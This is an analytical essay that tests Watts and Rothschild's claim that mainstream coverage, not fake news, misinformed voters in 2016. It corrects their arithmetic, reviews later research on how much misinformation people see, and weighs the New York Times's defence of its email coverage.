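# Duncan Watts and David Rothschild on fake news and the mainstream media

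## What did Watts and Rothschild claim about the 2016 election?

In December 2017, the sociologist Duncan Watts and the economist David Rothschild argued that American journalists were wrong to blame fake news for Donald Trump's election victory a year earlier. Many commentators believed that fake news on Facebook and Twitter had misled voters, but Watts and Rothschild thought there had been too little of it to matter much, and that established news organisations had done more to shape what voters knew. Their essay, *Don’t blame the election on fake news. Blame it on the media*, appeared in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), a magazine about the press. Both men worked at Microsoft Research. Watts had joined it in 2012 and had earlier been a professor of sociology at Columbia University, according to the Social Science Research Council (SSRC), which backed his later work on the subject.

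Fake news here means false or misleading information presented as legitimate news. In *The science of fake news*, Baum, Menczer and colleagues (2023) focus on the publisher, which copies the look of journalism but skips the editorial checks. The text first appeared in the journal Science in 2018, with Watts and Rothschild among its 16 authors. The mainstream media are the established organisations, such as the New York Times, the Washington Post, CNN and the broadcast networks. Prevalence is a given kind of content's share of what people see. It does not measure influence, because how often people see a story does not determine whether it changes their minds.

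Trump beat Hillary Clinton on 8 November 2016, although she was the favourite in the polls. Two separate email controversies had troubled her campaign. The first began with her use of a private email server for government business while she was secretary of state. The FBI investigated whether she had mishandled classified material, and its director, James Comey, recommended no charges in July 2016. On 28 October, eleven days before the vote, he told Congress in what became known as the Comey letter that agents had found more emails that might be relevant to the case. The second controversy involved messages stolen by hackers, whom US intelligence agencies linked to Russia, from the Democratic National Committee, which runs the party, and from Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta. These messages had nothing to do with her server, but people came to use "Clinton's emails" to refer to both.

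After the election, a different explanation took hold, that fake news on social media had helped sway the result. In November 2016, BuzzFeed News' widely cited *Viral Fake Election News Outperformed Real News on Facebook* compared the twenty best-performing false election stories from the last three months of the campaign with the twenty best from 19 major news sites. The false stories drew 8,711,000 shares, reactions and comments, and the real ones drew 7,367,000. One hoax claimed that the pope had endorsed Trump. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a pretty crazy idea" that such stories had helped sway the result. A year later, in *Hearing Before the United States Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, Facebook's general counsel, Colin Stretch (2017), estimated that content from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian outfit that ran fake accounts, might have reached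 126 million people.

### The argument

Watts and Rothschild complained that reporters kept repeating numbers like these without comparing them with the far larger total of what people see online. They also doubted that the stories persuaded anyone. They thought the most popular hoaxes were so outlandish that they "most likely" reached mainly readers who already agreed with the sentiment and passed them on to show allegiance or for fun. They held this view despite polls in which almost half of Trump's supporters believed that Clinton was running a paedophile ring out of a Washington pizzeria. They offered no data on who read the hoaxes or why.

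Watts and Rothschild blamed the mainstream media, rather than fake news, for leaving voters so poorly informed. They argued that it spent the campaign on scandals and on horse-race coverage, meaning reports about who is ahead and why, at the expense of what the candidates would do in office. By their count, the Times ran ten front-page stories on Clinton's emails in six days, and only ten that gave any detail of either candidate's policies in the last 69 days of the campaign. They were describing a failure of agenda setting, the media's influence on which issues the public thinks about. They wrote that journalists, who see themselves as observers, affect events by choosing what to cover.

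Watts and Rothschild's third complaint was that, after the election, journalists criticized Facebook, Google, Russian hackers and even the American public but barely examined their own role. They thought this was a double standard. If the press could be excused because Trump kept upending the rules of campaigning, then Facebook could be excused because it had no reason to expect anyone to misuse its advertising system. They argued that choosing between censorship and complicity in spreading lies was as hard as covering Trump.

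The headline is blunter than the article. Watts and Rothschild accept that fake news is a real problem and that social media has contributed to polarisation. They see a potentially more serious threat in hyperpartisan sites such as Breitbart, which publish strongly slanted political news, not all of it false. Unlike hoax sites, these drew substantial engagement on social media, though still less than the mainstream outlets as a group. The two categories overlap, since BuzzFeed News found its false stories on both hoax sites and hyperpartisan blogs. Watts and Rothschild do not think the Times did worse than its peers. They conclude that repairing the information system is "at least as much" about improving real news as about stopping fake news. A version they wrote for a workshop that same month, printed in the Annenberg School for Communication's *Understanding and Addressing the Disinformation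 Ecosystem* (2017), has "much more" instead of "at least as much". Only the magazine version thanks outside scholars for corrections, so its milder wording is probably the later one.

### Checking the sums

The case that fake news was too small rests on a few pieces of arithmetic, all of which a reader can redo. For the BuzzFeed stories, Watts and Rothschild assumed 1.5 billion Facebook users, 100 days, and one share, reaction or comment per user per day:

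8,711,000 ÷ (1,500,000,000 × 100 × 1) ≈ 0.00006, or 0.006% of user actions

One action a day is probably too low, as Watts and Rothschild acknowledge, and a higher guess would shrink the share further. Two other choices make the share too small. The 1.5 billion users are worldwide, and most of them had little reason to share hoaxes about an American election. Using only American users, roughly 200 million, raises the share to about 0.04%. The numerator is also too small because it covers only twenty stories rather than all fake news, and BuzzFeed News warned that it might have missed other hits.

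A more basic problem is that, by the same calculation, any list of twenty items would be a tiny share of activity on a platform as large as Facebook. BuzzFeed's twenty mainstream stories come to 0.005%. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024), a Nature article that Watts and Rothschild co-authored, reports that the twenty most-viewed Facebook posts in the United States in early 2023 had 776.3 million views between them, which was 0.04% of all views. The 0.006% is therefore a fair answer to someone who thinks hoaxes had flooded Facebook, but it is not evidence that hoaxes mattered less than mainstream news.

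That comparison depends on the essay's other argument, which is about how many stories mainstream outlets published. The Washington Post published more than 50,000 stories in 18 months, and the Times, CNN and HuffPost each published more than 30,000. Not all were about the election, but Watts and Rothschild think it safe to assume thousands were. BuzzFeed News had already acknowledged in its notes on method that large news sites get more engagement on Facebook overall than fake news sites do.

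Watts and Rothschild also overstated the size of Russian advertising relative to Facebook's revenue. Facebook had traced more than 3,000 ads, costing about $100,000, to Russian accounts. Watts and Rothschild divided the company's revenue for the last quarter of 2016, $8.8 billion, into $96 million a day and concluded that the ads came to roughly 0.1% of daily advertising revenue. The $8.8 billion is revenue of every kind, but Facebook (2017) reported $8.63 billion from advertising, so the difference hardly alters the result. The time span matters much more. According to Stretch, the Russians spent the money between June 2015 and August 2017, so the essay compares more than two years of spending with one day of revenue. The $100,000 is less than 0.0004% of the $26.9 billion that Facebook earned from advertising in 2016 alone.

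Ad spending is a poor measure of reach. The ads promoted about 120 Facebook pages, whose 80,000 posts cost nothing to publish and reached many more people. Stretch estimated that 11.4 million people saw the ads. About 29 million got the posts directly in their feeds, and sharing might have brought the total to 126 million.

The number most in need of correction is based on the 126 million figure. Watts and Rothschild took that figure from a Times story of 30 October 2017 (CJR printed the date as 3 October), which also said that Facebook users had seen 11 trillion posts over the same period. They divided 11 trillion by 126 million and got "roughly 87,000 for every fake exposure". But this divides a number of viewings by a number of people. Someone who scrolled past fifty Russian posts counts once in the 126 million but would count fifty times in a true tally of exposures. The result is therefore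 the number of posts seen for each person reached, rather than for each exposure, and is not very useful.

Stretch's testimony gives the ratio Watts and Rothschild wanted, with Russian content making up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds, or 1 item in 23,000. His testimony also shows that the 11 trillion figure covers only posts from pages, the accounts that businesses, celebrities and causes use. Americans saw more than 33 trillion stories when friends' updates and other items are included. One in 23,000 of those is about 1.4 billion exposures, or around eleven for each of the 126 million people. Budak and colleagues cite the rounded figure of 0.004%, which works out to 1 in 25,000.

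Watts and Rothschild therefore made Russian posts look nearly four times rarer than Facebook estimated. Their conclusion still holds because the corrected figure, 1 in 23,000 stories, is also tiny. Facebook served the average American about 220 stories a day, so at that rate an average user would have come across a Russian post once every three and a half months. Some of those encounters came after the election, since the count runs into 2017. Budak and colleagues grant that the totals are "huge in absolute terms" but still expect the effects to have been small. Russian videos on YouTube had 309,000 views in all, on a site where people watched five billion videos a day. On Twitter, the Russian-linked share was just under 0.75%, far higher than on Facebook, but it was a share of tweets about the election rather than of everything in the feed.

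None of these figures measures how much fake news Americans saw in total. In 2020, Watts, Rothschild and three co-authors estimated that it made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet. The figures also leave out Russian work that reached voters through journalists. Stretch described accounts tied to Russian military intelligence that invented personas, under the name DC Leaks, to pass stolen information to journalists. When reporters wrote about hacked material, a foreign operation became mainstream coverage, so the essay's contrast between Russian meddling and the failings of the press does not hold there.

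The figures for Russian posts on Facebook come from Facebook itself. Baum and colleagues, including Watts and Rothschild, advise readers to dismiss a platform's claims about its handling of misinformation as self-serving if third parties cannot verify them. One such claim, similar to the 0.004% figure, was Facebook's statement that malicious actors accounted for less than a tenth of 1% of the civic content shared on its site.

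### The Microsoft question

Watts and Rothschild's essay goes easy on technology companies, which invites questions because Microsoft employed them both. Nobody hid the connection, since CJR named their employer in a note at the end and Microsoft Research lists the essay among its publications. Microsoft competes with Google and is not part of Facebook, but it owns the social network LinkedIn. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) count Microsoft among four companies with a platform to protect.

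They examined 295 articles in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. In 49% of them at least one author had recent industry funding, employment or collaboration of a sort that the journals' rules cover, yet only 20% of the articles revealed any such link. Papers with ties to industry were unusually common in research on people sharing misinformation and scarce in research on how the platforms themselves work. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cannot tell whether companies steer researchers or simply support those whose interests already suit them. A magazine essay falls outside their sample. (Two of the four authors belong to a university centre that has itself taken Microsoft money, as they disclose.)

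An interviewer for Undark asked Rothschild the question directly in October 2024, in *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?*, an interview about the Nature article. He replied that his four co-authors were academics and that the journal had kept the paper under review from October 2021 to April 2024. He said Microsoft Research follows the model of Bell Labs, the telephone company's old laboratory, and does not vet what its staff publish. He also thought the subject was "pretty far afoot" from Microsoft's business.

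Much of that doesn't apply to the 2017 essay, whose two authors both worked for Microsoft and which went through no review of that kind. The point about vetting does apply, but it is a weaker defence than it sounds, because a company can get research it likes without censoring anyone, by hiring people already inclined to do it. The ties in the Nature article also go beyond Rothschild's job. Its authors declare no competing interests and then list, for transparency, Watts's and Ceren Budak's past employment at Microsoft, Watts's funding from Google and Brendan Nyhan's from Meta, Facebook's parent company.

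The mistakes in Watts and Rothschild's arithmetic are some indirect evidence about motive, and they suggest haste more than a favour to an employer. If the two had bent their numbers to suit the industry, the mistakes should all make fake news look smaller than it was. The worldwide user count and the 87,000 do, but comparing two years of Russian advertising with a single day's revenue makes it look hundreds of times larger.

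## How much fake news do Americans see, and does a small share mean little harm?

In their 2017 essay, Watts and Rothschild relied on Facebook's totals and some guesswork. By 2020 they had much better data. Watts, now at the University of Pennsylvania, and Rothschild had joined Jennifer Allen of MIT, Baird Howland of the media research organisation Harmony Labs and Markus Mobius of Microsoft Research. The five tried to add up everything Americans watched and read on televisions, computers and phones from January 2016 to December 2018. Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* that fake news made up 0.15% of the total.

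### Building the estimate

No single company records all three kinds of screen, so the researchers combined several panels, groups of people who let a company log what they watch or visit. For television, they used a national panel of about 100,000 people run by Nielsen, an audience-measurement firm. They defined news broadly, counting roughly 400 programmes that included morning shows, celebrity programmes such as TMZ and late-night comedy as well as the evening bulletins.

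They used a Comscore panel for computers and phones, which measures the time people spend on different sites and apps. News meant time on more than 800 websites that mainly cover subjects such as politics, business and world affairs. Fake news meant time on 98 websites that researchers, fact-checkers or journalists had identified as fake, deceptive, low-quality or hyperpartisan. Because whole sites were classified, every article on a listed site counts as fake news even if it is true, and a false article in the New York Times counts as news. The list includes Breitbart, so the 0.15% covers much more than hoaxes.

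People also see headlines on Facebook or Google that they never click. To estimate this exposure, the researchers used a third panel, Nielsen's record of desktop web browsing, which shows the page each visitor came from. If 5% of the links that people followed out of Facebook led to news sites, the researchers would count 5% of all time on Facebook as time spent seeing news. They estimated exposure to fake news in the same way, and used the same method for Twitter, Reddit and the main search engines. YouTube hosts its own videos, so they sampled 360,000 of them, weighted by viewing time, and counted those that YouTube labels "news and politics".

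The method assumes that people click on things in proportion to how often they see them. It probably overestimates the amount of news on Facebook, because it doesn't count family photographs and other posts without outside links. It could overestimate fake news, because lurid headlines may attract more than their share of clicks, or underestimate it, because false memes have no link to click.

On average, Americans spent 460 minutes a day on media, and about 400 of those minutes had nothing to do with news. They spent 54 minutes on television news and 9.7 on online news, including headlines they only scrolled past. Even 18-to-24-year-olds spent more time on television news than on online news, nine minutes a day compared with five. People aged 55 and over spent 94 minutes on television news and 13 on online news. Older people also saw more fake news, but no age group averaged more than a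 minute of it a day.

### Forty-one seconds a day

The 0.15% is a share of all media, most of which is entertainment. Turning it back into time makes it easier to compare with other things:

0.0015 × 460 minutes = 0.69 minutes, or about 41 seconds a day

| Compared with | Minutes a day | Fake news as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All media | 460 | 0.15% |
| All time online | 227 | 0.3% |
| All news | 63.7 | 1.1% |
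| Online news | 9.7 | 7.1% |

Allen and colleagues give the 0.15% and round the share of all news to 1%. The other two percentages are calculated from their rounded averages, and the last would be 6.6% if the 9.7 minutes exclude fake news. That last percentage is close to the result of a study, cited by Budak and colleagues, that measured visits instead of minutes. In that study, 490 untrustworthy sites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election.

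The same 41 seconds can therefore sound trivial or fairly serious, depending on the comparison. All news is a better comparison than all media for judging where Americans get their picture of politics, since people learn little about either candidate from hours of football and video games. Fake news is still only about 1% of all news consumption. The 7% figure matters to anyone concerned with the internet in particular.

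Americans got about 63 minutes of ordinary news for every 41 seconds of fake news, so a minute of fake news would have to sway people roughly 90 times as much as a minute of ordinary news to have the same total effect. But most ordinary news is presumably accurate, so if the concern is false belief, the comparison should include only the part that misleads people. If just over 1% of ordinary news did so, it would supply as many misleading minutes as all 98 fake news sites combined.

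### What the estimate leaves out

Allen and colleagues did not measure how much ordinary news is misleading, which they said was beyond the scope of the paper. Television accounts for about 85% of the news in their data, and they classified none of it as fake because they reasoned that no television station is devoted to deliberate falsehood as some websites are. Even if they are right about stations, a false claim on a cable news programme adds nothing to the 0.15%.

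They nevertheless suggest that ordinary news, or avoiding the news, is a more likely source of public ignorance and polarisation than fake news. (The sentence in their abstract is garbled and could also mean "as likely".) Their data cannot test this, because the panels recorded what people watched and visited but not what they believed. They acknowledge that measuring how common fake news is cannot settle how much it influences people. Rothschild was less careful in Inverse's *How much news is actually fake*, where he argued that television news is so dominant that concerns about misinformation "should really focus there". Television's large audience is a good reason to look for errors there, but it is not evidence that television news contains more of them.

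Some people also see much more fake news than average. Among the desktop panelists, 1.97% saw more fake news than mainstream news online, though most of them read very little news of any kind. The share of all panelists who also spent at least a minute a day on fake news was 0.7%, or 0.32% without hyperpartisan sites. If the panelists were typical of the country's roughly 250 million adults, 0.7% would be about 1.75 million people.

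Allen and colleagues have a stronger case when they complain about what researchers choose to study. They searched Google Scholar for academic work published since January 2017 and found 2,210 titles containing "fake news" but only 329 containing "television news" or "TV news". Only one title combined misinformation with television, and that article was about how often patients survive resuscitation in television shows.

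### Can rare falsehoods do great harm?

In June 2024, Nature published two opposing articles on the same day. In a review, Budak and colleagues argued that people overestimate how much misinformation the average user sees. In a comment, the psychologist Ullrich Ecker and colleagues argued that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than many people realise. In the passage that Undark quoted, they said concern about election misinformation is justified because falsehoods can increase polarisation and weaken trust in elections. In *Why misinformation must not be ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025) disputed the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence. They worried that policymakers would take such claims as permission to ignore misinformation.

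Budak and colleagues argue that a small fringe sees most misinformation and that many in this fringe seek it out, though they do not deny that it can do harm. On Twitter around the 2016 election, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. On the web, the fifth of Americans with the most conservative media diets made 62% of the visits to untrustworthy sites. If time was divided in the same way as visits, that fifth would have averaged a little over two minutes of fake news a day and everyone else about twenty seconds.

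The effects of a single message tend to fade quickly. Someone who sees a hoax now and then has time to forget it, but a heavy user sees another the next day. Budak and colleagues therefore want to judge platforms by what their heaviest users see rather than by the average. They limit their conclusions mostly to the United States and Western Europe because there is little research on other regions, where they expect misinformation to be more common.

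Rothschild told Undark that he did not necessarily think the opposing comment was wrong, and described the dispute as "a talking past each other". He is partly right, because misinformation can be rare for most people and still do serious harm to some. But the two sides also disagree about whether the harm stays within the fringe.

Berger (2024), a researcher on extremism, thinks that a small share of fake news does not mean little harm. Budak and colleagues say that politicians and journalists often spread viral falsehoods to far larger audiences than the falsehoods reach directly online. Berger replies that politicians and journalists may be the most important consumers of online misinformation. If a television host repeats a false tweet, the small number of people who saw the original hardly matters. A measure of online exposure would record almost nothing, and Allen and colleagues would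 count the broadcast as ordinary news.

Berriche's doctoral thesis, *Tu crois que c'est vrai?* (2024), offers some support for this from France. Berriche identified the people who had shared stories on French Twitter that fact-checkers classed as fake news. They were a small group, no less educated than other users but more political and more critical of institutions. Berriche thinks they probably help put their side's opinions on the public agenda, because they also shared so much news of every kind. Watts and Rothschild blamed journalists for the agenda in 2016, but journalists may have taken part of it from people like these. Neither Berger nor Berriche measures how often that happens.

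Other critics object to the definition of misinformation. Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024), in *Misinformed about misinformation*, argue that Budak and colleagues found little misinformation because they counted only false claims from unreliable clickbait sites. That is not quite fair, since Budak and colleagues were reviewing other people's measurements, and the estimate they took from the 2020 paper includes Breitbart. But the estimate leaves out slanted stories in mainstream outlets, and Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw think counting those would reveal much larger effects.

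### The vaccine study

Allen and Watts tested something close to that idea with David Rand of MIT in a May 2024 paper in Science. Many people had blamed false stories on social media for Americans' reluctance to take the COVID-19 vaccine. The three researchers compared stories that Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation with unflagged stories that still made people warier of the vaccine.

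The total effect of a story depends on how many people see it and how much it changes each person's mind. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) estimates how 13,206 vaccine-related links affected the vaccination intentions of about 233 million American Facebook users. It uses crowdsourcing and machine learning to extend the results of experiments with 18,725 participants to those links. The unflagged stories had an estimated 46 times as much impact as the flagged ones.

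Audience size explains the gap. The unflagged stories were less persuasive, according to MIT Sloan (2024), but far more people saw them. A Science feature on the Pulitzer Center's website reports that far more people saw the five most-read vaccine articles on Facebook in the first three months of 2021 than saw all the flagged vaccine content. Some of those five articles came from reputable outlets and had misleading headlines. In their Scientific American article *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'*, Allen and Rand name the Chicago Tribune among the outlets whose coverage of rare deaths after vaccination was misleading.

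The researchers estimate that intentions to get vaccinated would have been 2.3 percentage points higher on average without the unflagged stories. VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* quotes their estimate that this would have meant about 3 million more vaccinated Americans. Dividing 2.3 by 46 gives an effect of only about 0.05 points for the flagged stories. Both effects are probably underestimates, because the data cover only links, not videos, photographs or text posts.

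This is the best evidence for Watts and Rothschild's view that mainstream outlets can mislead more people than fake news does. It is also evidence that what people read on Facebook matters, since 3 million vaccinations is a large effect. But that figure is an estimate from a model, and it concerns vaccines rather than votes. Flagged stories may also have been rare partly because fact-checking worked.

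Calling the unflagged stories misinformation raises another problem. The researchers identified harmful stories by their effect on readers, and an accurate report of a death can also put people off a vaccine. A newspaper could avoid a misleading headline about such a death, but it could hardly refuse to report it. Allen and Rand accept that studying misleading but not necessarily false content invites accusations of bias. They think sticking to obvious falsehoods is worse, because researchers then miss most of what misinforms people.

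### Has the share changed since 2018?

The 0.15% figure covers a period before the pandemic and before short videos took over much of social media. Rothschild told Undark that TikTok, Reels and YouTube Shorts offer a very different experience from the news feeds of a few years earlier. More recent studies don't provide a comparable new figure because they don't repeat the 2020 calculation across television, computers and phones, but they do give some idea of the direction of change.

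Visits to untrustworthy websites have become less common. Bruns (2026), in *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites*, reports a conference talk by Ross Dahlke, who tracked the browsing of about 1,100 Americans around the 2020 and 2024 elections. In 2016, 44% of people had visited at least one such site during the election period. The figure fell to 26% in 2020 and 16% in 2024. Facebook supplied 16% of the traffic to these sites in 2016 but only 3% later. Visits to problematic sites with AI-generated content rose between 2020 and 2024 but remained few. However, these percentages include anyone who visited at least once, and they would not include someone who had switched from hoax websites to false videos on TikTok.

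News links shared on Twitter, now called X, came from slightly less reliable sites after Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022. Özturan and colleagues (2025), in *Declining information quality under new platform governance*, scored the links using reliability ratings out of 100 from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Among registered American voters, the average score had been rising by 0.34 points a month. It dropped by 1.45 points at the takeover and then fell by 0.37 points a month. A wider sample of tweets from around the world showed a similar decline. Low-quality sources still made up only about 10% of the links. The study measures what people shared rather than what they saw, and its data stop in spring 2023, when X cut off the researchers' access.

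The most detailed figures for Facebook and Instagram appeared in July 2026 but describe 2020. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, used Meta's records for all active adult users in the United States. They counted posts from pages, groups, accounts and websites that had repeatedly published misinformation, which included many posts without links that the 2020 paper would have missed. These sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. The 1.1% is a share of the Facebook feed, while the 0.15% is a share of all media, so the difference is not evidence of a rise.

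The averages again hide a heavily exposed minority. About 53 million accounts, or 23% of Facebook users, received nearly 80% of the untrustworthy content. For the most exposed 2.5%, nearly 6 million accounts, untrustworthy sources supplied about 60% of the political and social posts they saw from pages and groups.

Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also ran an experiment that tested more directly whether fake news does harm. For three months around the 2020 election, they removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 volunteers. Exposure fell by about 70%, but they found no measurable effect on attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had previously seen a lot of this material.

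Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) thinks the study is good but warns against reading too much into it. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), he points out that a source counted as untrustworthy only after fact-checkers had flagged it twice. Meta was already limiting falsehoods with 63 emergency measures, so the experiment removed content from feeds that had fewer falsehoods than usual. It also removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. Doing this for three months is a weak test of beliefs people may have held for years. Twelve of the 30 authors are current or former Meta employees, although the lead academics took no money from the company and had the final say over the text.

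Meta ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States in April 2025. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that exposure to falsehoods there "could increase considerably" as a result. Their data, the browsing data from 2024 and the links shared on X up to 2023 cannot show whether it has.

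## What did the press cover, and how does the Times answer?

Watts and Rothschild based the other half of their argument, the charge against the mainstream media, on a sentence count by researchers at Harvard and MIT and on their own study of the New York Times. Only the sentence count supports the charge that the press treated the two candidates unequally. The Times study shows that the front page carried very little about policy and had a late burst of stories on one subject.

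### The Harvard count

Faris, Roberts and colleagues (2017), in *Partisanship, Propaganda, & Disinformation*, analysed more than two million election stories that about 70,000 online sources published from May 2015 until the vote. Watts and Rothschild used the part of this work in which Faris and colleagues searched the stories of 50 prominent outlets for sentences that linked a candidate to a particular scandal or policy issue.

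Watts and Rothschild reported in CJR that Clinton's emails got 65,000 sentences and all of Trump's scandals together got 40,000. All of Clinton's scandals together got about four times as many sentences as her policies, while Trump's policies got one and a half times as many as his scandals. Faris and colleagues showed these totals in a bar chart without printing the numbers, which may be why other readers give slightly different figures. The Nation's *How Right-Wing Media Played the Mainstream Press in the 2016 Election* gives almost 70,000 sentences for the emails and about 22,000 more for the Clinton Foundation, the family's charity.

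"All of Trump's scandals" is an exaggeration, because the researchers searched for only five: Russia, his taxes, his treatment of women, Trump University and the Trump Foundation. Watts and Rothschild also say that the emails got more than twice as many sentences as all of Clinton's policy positions, but the chart they reprinted covers only trade, immigration and jobs, not health care, education or climate change. The chart also has no category for Trump's insults to the family of a dead soldier, which they list among the scandals the press should have pursued. In a separate analysis of immigration coverage, Faris and colleagues found that more sentences were about Trump's quarrel with the soldier's father, Khizr Khan, than about any other subject. A keyword search can evidently count coverage of a Trump scandal as coverage of his policies.

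All these gaps make the imbalance look larger than it was. But there was probably still an imbalance, since the missing Trump scandals would have to add 25,000 sentences for his total to match the emails alone, and about 47,000 to match the emails and the Clinton Foundation together.

The count measures the subject of coverage, not its hostility. Faris and colleagues coded the 100 stories that other sites linked to most and found more critical coverage of Trump than of Clinton, but the coverage of the two candidates differed in subject. In a Gallup survey from July to September 2016, Americans most often associated Clinton with her emails and the Clinton Foundation, and Trump with immigration and Mexico. Agenda setting would produce this pattern, though the survey cannot show that the coverage caused it.

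Watts and Rothschild stress that professional journalists wrote the 65,000 sentences, not Russian hackers. But the email category covers the stolen messages as well as the private server, so hackers supplied the material for some of those sentences. Faris and colleagues, whose study produced the 65,000 figure, give hyperpartisan media part of the blame for it. They think right-wing media and activists pushed stories about Clinton into the mainstream press. One of them, Yochai Benkler, told The Nation that mainstream journalists were at times "being played, or manipulated".

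### Sixty-nine days of the Times

Watts and Rothschild chose the Times for its influence, and because they thought if such a serious paper did not explain the issues, few others would. They collected all 399 articles on its printed front page between 1 September and 8 November 2016, and all 13,481 articles on its website. They sorted the campaign coverage into scandals and other personal matters, policy, and a miscellaneous group that was mostly horse-race coverage.

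| | Front page | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on the campaign or candidates | 150 | 1,433 |
| Scandals and personal matters | 54 (36%) | 291 (20%) |
| Policy | 16 (11%) | 70 (5%) |
| Policy, with some detail of a candidate's plans | 10 (7%) | 60 (4%) |
| Miscellaneous | 80 (53%) | 1,072 (75%) |

The website's miscellaneous figure is the remainder after subtracting the other groups, and it may include articles on Bill Clinton or Ivanka Trump that had little to do with the campaign. Of the ten front-page articles that covered policy in detail, five compared the candidates, four covered only Trump's plans, and one covered only Clinton's.

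Trump was the subject of 29 front-page scandal stories and Clinton of 25. But ten of the stories about Clinton's emails appeared in the six days from 29 October to 3 November, just after the Comey letter. In the same six days the front page carried six articles on the state of the race, one on Trump's business and none on policy. Watts and Rothschild write that these ten email stories equalled the front-page stories on "all policy issues combined" in 69 days, but the Times ran 16 front-page policy stories in that time, of which only ten gave details.

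If the ten email stories are among Clinton's 25 and the business story is among Trump's 29, the Times ran 28 front-page stories about Trump's scandals and 15 about Clinton's on the other 63 days. On that count, Trump's scandals got nearly twice as many front-page stories as Clinton's for most of the autumn, until coverage shifted to the emails less than two weeks before the election.

Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026), in *The Media Bias Detector*, a paper that Watts and Rothschild co-authored, use the ten stories to illustrate selection bias, which is slant that comes from which topics a news organisation covers and how much. Each story could be accurate and neutral in tone, and together they could still give readers a distorted idea of what was at stake. (Haider and colleagues place the stories in the eight days before the election, but by the essay's account all ten had run by 3 November,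 five days before it.)

Framing bias is slant in how a chosen topic is presented, even when every stated fact is true. Watts and Rothschild's best example is health care. In October 2016, the Times ran four front-page articles on the Affordable Care Act, or Obamacare, all about trouble in the insurance market. None mentioned that the law had expanded Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, or explained that subsidies protected most buyers in the law's marketplaces from rising prices. The Times did explain this protection in March 2017. A reader of the October articles could have believed every word and wrongly concluded that most customers were about to pay much more.

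However, the missing facts may have been on the inside pages. Two researchers read every front-page article and disagreed only once about policy, so their sorting was consistent, but they coded only the text printed on the front page. If they judged the health articles the same way, they would have missed an explanation of subsidies on an inside page. The rule also makes ten a low estimate of how many front-page articles described a candidate's plans somewhere in their full text. It is a fair estimate of how many described those plans to people who read only the front page.

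Watts and Rothschild sorted the website's articles with a computer search for certain words in headlines and first paragraphs. The words "tax", "Russia" and "women" marked an article as a Trump scandal, while "immigrat" and "econom" marked it as policy. An article about Trump's tax plan could therefore count as a scandal if it contained none of the policy words. The researchers read the articles marked as policy and removed those that were not, but they describe no similar check on the scandal articles. These mistakes would tend to exaggerate scandal coverage and understate policy coverage. Still, the website had 4.2 scandal articles for each policy article and the hand-coded front page had 3.4, so the word list is unlikely to explain the shortage of policy coverage.

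### The paper's defence

Dean Baquet, who ran the Times newsroom in 2016, told the New Yorker in 2022 that he had no regrets about the email stories. Press Watch's *New York Times editor Dean Baquet doesn’t care what you think*, a hostile commentary on the interview, quotes his reason: "It was a serious F.B.I. investigation." In 2020 he had defended the paper's use of the hacked emails on its podcast, The Daily. PressThink's *Responsible parties at the New York Times explain to the country* (2020) summarizes him as saying that the emails contained important stories and that declining to publish important information is "a political act". He denied that the paper had been harder on Clinton because it expected her to win.

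Baquet's defence is a good argument for covering the emails, but the complaint is that the Times covered them out of proportion. Watts and Rothschild do not think the Times should have ignored them, and Haider and colleagues accept that the private server was arguably a matter of public interest. An FBI investigation of a presidential candidate justifies coverage, and news about it just before an election justifies prominent coverage, but that news does not by itself justify ten front-page stories in six days when the FBI did not yet know whether the new emails mattered.

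Editors also had options besides publishing or suppressing the emails. In Nieman Reports' *Let's Correct the Record on the Media's Handling of the Clinton Email*, a former newspaper journalist points out that WikiLeaks released the Podesta emails in small batches every day for the last month of the campaign. By reporting on each batch, newspapers let WikiLeaks decide how often the subject made news. The writer thinks newspapers should have demanded to see the whole collection first. That would have been difficult while rivals were publishing, but editors could have given the minor stories less prominence. On The Daily, host Michael Barbaro pointed out to Baquet that the Times had published less important stories from the emails as well as important ones.

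Baquet also rejected the idea that the Times had been tougher on Clinton than on Trump. Watts and Rothschild's count supports him, with 29 front-page stories on Trump's scandals and 25 on Clinton's. Press Watch replies that the numbers should not have been close, because the allegations against Trump were much more serious. It cites Thomas Patterson of Harvard, who found that major news organisations' coverage of the two candidates was almost equally negative in tone. But counting stories cannot settle how much attention each scandal deserved, which is a matter of judgement.

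David Remnick, the New Yorker's editor, made the complaint about proportion most clearly when he interviewed the Times's publisher, A.G. Sulzberger, in June 2023. In the exchange that Nieman Reports reproduces, Remnick said the problem was the number of pieces, not that the paper had reported on the emails. Sulzberger answered by comparing the critics to Hasidic Jews in New York who had objected to the paper's reporting on their schools. He also doubted that any other news organisation had done "more, and more aggressive, reporting" on Trump as a candidate. In the radio version, On the Media's *A. G. Sulzberger on Bias and Objectivity at The New York Times*, he said people in Silicon Valley similarly complain that each article about them may be defensible but the total is disproportionate.

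Sulzberger is right that many groups object to how much attention they get, and a paper that gave in to all of them would be useless. But some of these complaints may be justified. Counting stories is one way to find out, and he offered no count. Aggressive reporting on Trump is a fair reply to the charge of favouring him, but it does not explain the week of email stories or the shortage of policy coverage.

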